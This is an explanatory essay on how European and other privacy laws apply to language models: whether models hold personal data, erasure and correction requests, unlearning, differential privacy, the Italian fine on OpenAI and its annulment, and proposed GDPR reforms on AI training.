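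The argument from tokens is weak, because computers store all text as numbers and a phone number in a text file is no less personal for being encoded. The test should be whether the model can output the number with the right name. The argument from effort is better, but it depends on the attacker needing the training data to recognise a hit, and a man looking for his former partner's new address can check the answer by going there.

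Not every German regulator agreed. Baden-Württemberg's authority wrote in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The Swiss law firm VISCHER proposed a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. The answer could therefore differ between companies using the same model.

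In December 2024, responding to a request from Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected Hamburg's proposed general rule in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB said that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in encoded form. A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood, for any data subject, that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

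Authorities have to apply this test case by case, and the developer must supply the evidence. The EDPB suggests looking at how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks. Resistance to one kind of attack is not evidence of resistance to others. A model that anyone can download needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. If the documents do not convince the authority, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

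The words "any data subject" make the test strict. A model that reproduces one email address in a thousand does well on average but still fails the test for the people whose addresses it reproduces. A general-purpose model trained on ordinary web text seems unlikely to pass without strong protection during training, although the EDPB does not draw that conclusion. The EDPB's footnotes cite both the GPT-2 and the ChatGPT experiments.

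Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, has since taken a position closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. In July 2025 it said that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, and opened a public consultation on how to handle this (BfDI, 2025).

### What a developer can do with a request

Suppose a woman posted her phone number in a gardening forum years ago, and answers from a chatbot she has never used now falsely state that she once went bankrupt. She asks the chatbot's developer for access to her data, a correction and erasure.

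If the developer has kept its training data, it can search it. Nasr and colleagues built an index for looking up exact strings across terabytes of text, although the OECD report treats searching the data as a major obstacle. A similar search would find the woman's phone number. A search for her name would miss posts under a nickname and bring up everyone who shares her name, so she might have to provide more details about herself. The developer could then send her the passages and delete them. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, she can also object to the use of her data, as the EDPB points out. But deleting passages from the training set helps only with the next model. Correcting the training data may be impossible, because the bankruptcy may not appear in it.

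The developer can't look her up in the model's parameters. It can prompt the model with her name and send her the results, but this gives her only limited access, and the ChatGPT experiment shows that a negative result is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized her data. Engineers could try to change the parameters responsible for a memorized detail, as *Private Memorization Editing* proposes. Retraining without her data is the most reliable form of erasure, but a developer is unlikely to retrain a large model to remove one phone number. Hamburg's view is that she has no right to any of this, while the EDPB's view is that she may have one unless the developer can show that the model is anonymous.

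An output filter is much quicker. It blocks answers that contain her number or mention her together with bankruptcy. The data stay in the model, however, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can run it without the filter. Models prevented from reproducing a text verbatim also tend to paraphrase it, according to *Language Model Behavior*. Blocking her name is more reliable, but it also stops the chatbot from saying anything true about her or about other people with the same name. The developer would also have to keep a list of the details she wants erased.

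All three rights are easiest to exercise over the chat logs, which are ordinary stored records. If other people have asked the chatbot about her, the developer can search their conversations for her name, give her the statements about her without revealing who asked, and correct or delete those statements. Even HmbBfDI accepts that her rights apply to these logs.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for noyb's founder, Maximilian Schrems. According to *Generative AI and data protection*, OpenAI neither corrected the information nor responded to a request to know what data it was processing. By noyb's account, OpenAI said that it could block the date only by blocking everything about him. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described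 as the murderer of two of his children. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story after it began searching the web for information about people, but noyb objected that the false data could still be in the model. If Hamburg is right, the man can demand only that ChatGPT's output not contain the false story.

### Unlearning, differential privacy and the OECD's 2025 paper

Machine unlearning is a way to honour an erasure request after a model has been trained. The most thorough method is to delete the data and retrain, while approximate methods adjust the existing model to avoid that expense. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested the thorough method in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They gave GPT-2 extra training on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted, each appearing once. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every address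 it revealed from the text, and repeated the extra training from the original model.

The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but the same prompts now produced other people's. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deletion. These addresses had been nearly extractable from the start, and deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. Random variation between training runs did not explain the effect, because models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer distinct addresses. Erasing one person's data can therefore expose someone else's, though a web-scale model might behave differently from this small one.

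Borkar and colleagues did not test the approximate methods, the ones developers can afford. There is good reason to doubt these methods, because the ChatGPT experiment showed that later training can leave memorized text in place while making it harder to extract. Borkar and colleagues also saw models stop producing an address, then produce it again after training on similar text. If a developer reruns its old prompts and gets nothing, the data may only be hidden. Keeping personal data out of the training data looks more promising, because when the researchers doubled the number of addresses in it, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283.

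Differential privacy, which the OECD's 2024 report recommends, limits memorization during training. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of models that could result,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If both ε and δ are zero, the record has no effect on the model. In practice, developers cap how far each record can move the parameters and then add random noise. Carlini and colleagues list the usual drawbacks as heavier computation, slower training and a less useful model.

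Training with differential privacy still makes models much less capable. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch with ε of at most 2, and judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people. With ε at 2, one sequence can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 7. For someone who appears in ten sequences, the exponent rises to 20 and the factor to about 485 million, so the guarantee gives that person no real protection. Brown and colleagues raised this objection about secrets spread over many records. Developers also can't add differential privacy to a finished model, so it doesn't help people whose data are already in one. It could still help a new model pass the EDPB's anonymity test.

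The OECD returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies*. Neither its summary nor its abstract mentions the expert group. The paper covers two uses of these technologies: improving a model with confidential data, and building or sharing a model confidentially. For the first, it considers federated learning, secure multi-party computation (which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data) and trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor). For the second, it adds differential privacy and homomorphic encryption (which allows calculation on encrypted data). The OECD concludes that the technologies are "not silver bullets". Combining them can offset their individual weaknesses, but balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use remains difficult. The OECD recommends that governments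 support them with guidance, research funding and supervised trials.

That conclusion is sensible, but most of these tools address a different problem from the one in the woman's request. They let two hospitals, for example, train a model together without sharing patient records. The model may still reveal a patient's details to its users unless the hospitals also limit what it can memorize.

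## Lawful basis for training: rulings, law reform and later OECD work, 2024 to 2026

A developer needs a lawful basis for training a model on personal data, even if the model never reveals anyone's details. In April 2023 OpenAI told Italy's Garante that it relied on legitimate interests for training. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million and a court annulled the fine, but neither ruled on whether legitimate interests can justify the training.

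### The Italian fine

On 26 January 2024 the Garante notified OpenAI of suspected GDPR violations. In a decision adopted on 2 November and published on 20 December, it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, puts the fine at 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), €5.68 million of it was for failing to properly carry out the publicity campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023. The other €9.32 million was for missing age checks, poor privacy information, an unreported data leak and the lack of a documented lawful basis.

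The Garante made a narrow finding on lawful basis, that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal ground for training by the time ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. A controller must identify its ground before it starts processing and be able to prove that it did. OpenAI said it had relied on legitimate interests, but it first drafted its data protection impact assessment on 24 February 2023 and updated it that May. Its legitimate interests assessment was undated, and the company later said it had finished the first draft on the same day in February. The Garante also objected that the March 2023 privacy policy mentioned only a legitimate interest in developing services, which was too vague to tell people who did not use ChatGPT that they could object to training.

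OpenAI replied that it had collected its web data before the service was available in the EU, and that it was not subject to the GDPR at the launch. The Garante applied the GDPR from the launch, when the company began offering ChatGPT to people in the EU, so it did not have to decide whether European law covers training in California by a company with no European customers. On this reasoning, a developer with the same training set and properly dated documentation might have avoided this part of the fine.

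The Garante sent the Irish regulator its files on OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interests and on ChatGPT's false statements about people. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the authority of the country where a company has its EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante treated both issues as continuing after that date and kept the violations it considered finished by then.

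### The annulment in Rome

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, a single judge of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. She accepted the first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine the other nine, including OpenAI's challenge to the finding on lawful basis.

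The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up in the EU during an investigation. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the authority handling it has already adopted a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing violations, because the EDPB had written that the issue arises "mainly" with them. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that competence must be decided first, and that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the merits of each violation to determine who could hear the case. Other authorities with open files on OpenAI had already sent theirs to Ireland.

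Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the judge never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. The clearest example is the data leak. OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting it expired on 23 March 2023, and according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary the next day. If Italy has lost its power over that violation and Ireland never had any, no authority can act on it. Christakis and Monga also point to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up a month before the first fine, it could end every pending case.

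This is a serious problem, but the judge left open whether Ireland has power over the earlier conduct, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle that question. The ruling affects emergency action less. The judge noted that the GDPR still lets any affected authority take provisional measures in urgent cases, so a regulator could presumably still issue an order like the one of March 2023 against a company with a Dublin office.

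As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, according to PPC Land. It has continued to fine chatbot companies. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for violations that included poor privacy information and a late impact assessment, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

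The judgment gives developers no guidance on training. The judge did not address web scraping, so OpenAI can't cite the judgment as approval of it, and the company's critics can't rely on the Garante's findings because the decision that contained them no longer has legal effect.

### Applying legitimate interests to scraped data

The best European guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, which also set the test for whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB adopted it on 17 December 2024, three days before the Garante announced its fine. Under the opinion, a developer may rely on legitimate interests to train a model, but must first pass three tests. To see how strict these tests are, suppose a company copies millions of forum pages to train a general chatbot, including pages from the gardening forum where a woman once posted her phone number.

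The company first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. This requirement is relatively easy to meet. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and improving the detection of security threats. A company that could say only that the data might be useful one day would probably fail.

Next, the processing must be necessary, which it is not if the company could reach its goal with a model trained without personal data. Few general chatbots could avoid personal data entirely, because people expect them to know who the president of France is, but they do not need the woman's phone number. The test therefore mainly requires the company to filter the data it scrapes, and to explain why it could not have used a smaller or licensed collection, rather than forbidding scraping.

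The hardest test is balancing the company's interest against the rights of the people in the data, which depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect. The EDPB tells authorities to consider whether the data were public, where they came from, what relationship the person has with the company, and whether the person knows the information is online. The woman has no relationship with the company, and she could hardly have foreseen this use when she posted her number, years before chatbots became popular. The EDPB also warns that large-scale, indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves.

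A developer can improve its position with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. The EDPB suggests leaving out sensitive sources and websites that opt out of scraping, keeping a list of people who have opted out, and waiting between collecting data and training on them so that people can object. The waiting period helps only people who hear about it. According to Chiara, OpenAI told the Garante that 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Most people in such data have never dealt with OpenAI, and the company confirmed to the Garante that it had at first given non-users no way to opt out.

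The EDPB does not say whether the forum company passes, and leaves each case to the national authorities. This is frustrating for developers, but a general answer would have been wrong in some cases, because a model trained on filtered encyclopedias and newspapers affects people much less than one trained on every forum post its developer could find. The Opinion's weakness is that it does not weight its factors, so two authorities could examine the same training set and reach opposite results.

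### Models trained unlawfully

If a developer fails these tests, the finished model may still be in use by thousands of companies. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

If the model contains personal data and the developer continues to use the model, the authority must examine how far the unlawful training affects the later use. The answer depends partly on whether development and use are separate purposes. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the earlier violation counts against the developer in the balancing test.

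If a different company deploys the model, it has to make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, for instance by asking where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The annulment in Rome makes that last check less informative, because Italy no longer has a standing decision against OpenAI.

In the remaining scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not make that operation unlawful, although the law still covers any personal data that users later enter. This rule makes the dispute over whether models contain personal data more important. If Hamburg's regulator is right that language models never do, the rule covers every unlawfully trained language model, but it probably covers few of them under the EDPB's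 strict test for anonymity.

The EDPB says an authority can still punish the training itself with fines, temporary limits on processing or deletion of the unlawfully used data. Where partial deletion is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. This partly answers the OECD's question about deleting entire models, though the EDPB was discussing unlawful training and the OECD was asking about false statements that nobody can correct.

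### Britain's regulator and the Cologne ruling on Meta

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reached a similar position in December 2024, in the results of its consultation on generative AI. It said that legitimate interests was the only lawful basis available for training on scraped data under current practice. It was sceptical that scraping is always necessary, since developers can sometimes license data from publishers that collected them directly from people. It also warned that developers who tell people too little will struggle to pass the balancing test. The ICO's view gives some support to the OECD's claim that legitimate interests is the most suitable ground for generative AI.

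In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, Germany, refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. After a summary examination, the judges accepted legitimate interest as the lawful basis for the training and found no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. Users could make their posts private or object, and Meta had announced its plans in advance and taken steps to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

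The ruling offers only limited support to companies that scrape data. Meta could reach its users through its own apps, but a company that copies a forum usually cannot contact the people who wrote there. Even on Facebook, the safeguards were weaker for people without an account who appeared in someone else's post. The court also ruled in urgent proceedings, where courts do not examine the evidence in full.

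### Countries where consent plays a larger part

Canada's federal privacy law requires consent by default, and its exception for publicly available information is narrow. In 2021 the four Canadian authorities that later investigated ChatGPT found that Clearview AI had needed consent to scrape photographs of faces for its recognition system, and that photographs on social media did not qualify for the exception. That reasoning seems to cover much of the text in a chatbot's training set as well. But in May 2025 an Alberta judge held that the province's own narrow exception violated freedom of expression, partly because it would require consent for ordinary uses of the open web such as running a search engine.

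South Korea has moved closer to Europe. Its regulator listed the absence of consent among OpenAI's failures in July 2023, but a year later it published guidance that allows developers to rely on legitimate interests when they train on publicly available personal data. Korean law sets a higher bar than the GDPR, because the developer's interest must clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned. Japan does not generally require consent for collecting ordinary personal data, so long as the company announces its purpose or notifies people of it. It requires consent, with some exceptions, for sensitive data such as medical history, which scrapers can't easily avoid collecting. This requirement explains the limited scope of Japan's warning to OpenAI.

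The world's privacy regulators could agree only on general principles because their laws differ so much. In September 2025, at its meeting in Seoul, the Global Privacy Assembly adopted a resolution on using personal data to pre-train, train and fine-tune AI models. The title shows that its members consider each of these stages subject to privacy law, so a developer that fine-tunes someone else's model on customer emails has duties of its own. The resolution could not set one lawful basis for all members because their laws do not share one.

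### The EU's proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR to make the lawful basis for AI training explicit. The article was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interests to use personal data for training or operating AI, under certain conditions. The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data without direct identifiers would fall outside the GDPR for a company unable to re-identify the people concerned.

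In April 2026, the member states opposed Article 88c in a compromise text, although the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had supported it in February on condition that it came with safeguards, as Agence Europe (2026) reported. The next compromise, of 21 May, still left the article out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 21 October, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that restored the provision as Article 88bis. The position also kept the existing definition of personal data, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

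None of this is law yet. The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament, which will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Supporters of Article 88c mostly want legal certainty. Companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, but, as Cornelißen points out, the legal position is disputed, and the new article would settle it in the statute. Denmark made a political argument after the article was removed from the text, complaining in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was difficult to see "any real simplification" for AI. The Rome judgment arguably helps the supporters' case, because three years of investigation and litigation over ChatGPT produced no answer that a small company could use.

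The privacy organisation noyb has led the opposition. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the Council's text would make processing for AI lawful almost automatically, including the use of decades-old chats and data about people who were never customers of an AI company. The Council's text mentions the right to object and the duty to take protective measures, but noyb replies that both already apply under the GDPR. It expects large American companies to gain the most, because they hold the most data.

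The dispute depends on whether the balancing test survives. By Cornelißen's account, the new article refers to legitimate interests under Article 6 of the GDPR, which includes that test. If authorities still have to apply it, noyb's word "automatically" is too strong, but the article adds little certainty beyond what the EDPB already provides. If they may presume that the developer's interest prevails, developers get their certainty and people in the training data lose much of their protection. Noyb has a stronger argument about safeguards. The Commission's draft would have given people an unconditional right to object, whereas the GDPR ordinarily lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons. The unconditional right could have helped the woman on the gardening forum, provided she learned that she had it.

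### The expert group and the OECD after June 2024

The OECD's expert group took no formal part in these rulings and reforms, and its later public work seems to consist more of meetings than publications. Its co-chair Clara Neppel spoke on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy, in December 2024. In February 2025 the OECD held a session for privacy regulators in Paris.

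The OECD's most useful later work on training data is an October 2025 paper, *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*. It classifies how developers get their data, mainly by whether they collect it directly from people and organisations or obtain it from third parties. A chatbot company that trains on its users' conversations is collecting data directly, while licensed collections, open government data and scraped websites are third-party sources.

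The distinction between these methods matters in several of the disputes above, although the taxonomy does not determine which of them is lawful. A company that collects data directly can tell people what it is doing and let them opt out, as Meta did before the Cologne ruling. With licensed data, the publisher may be able to do this for the developer. When data is scraped, there is usually no one in a position to inform the people it concerns.
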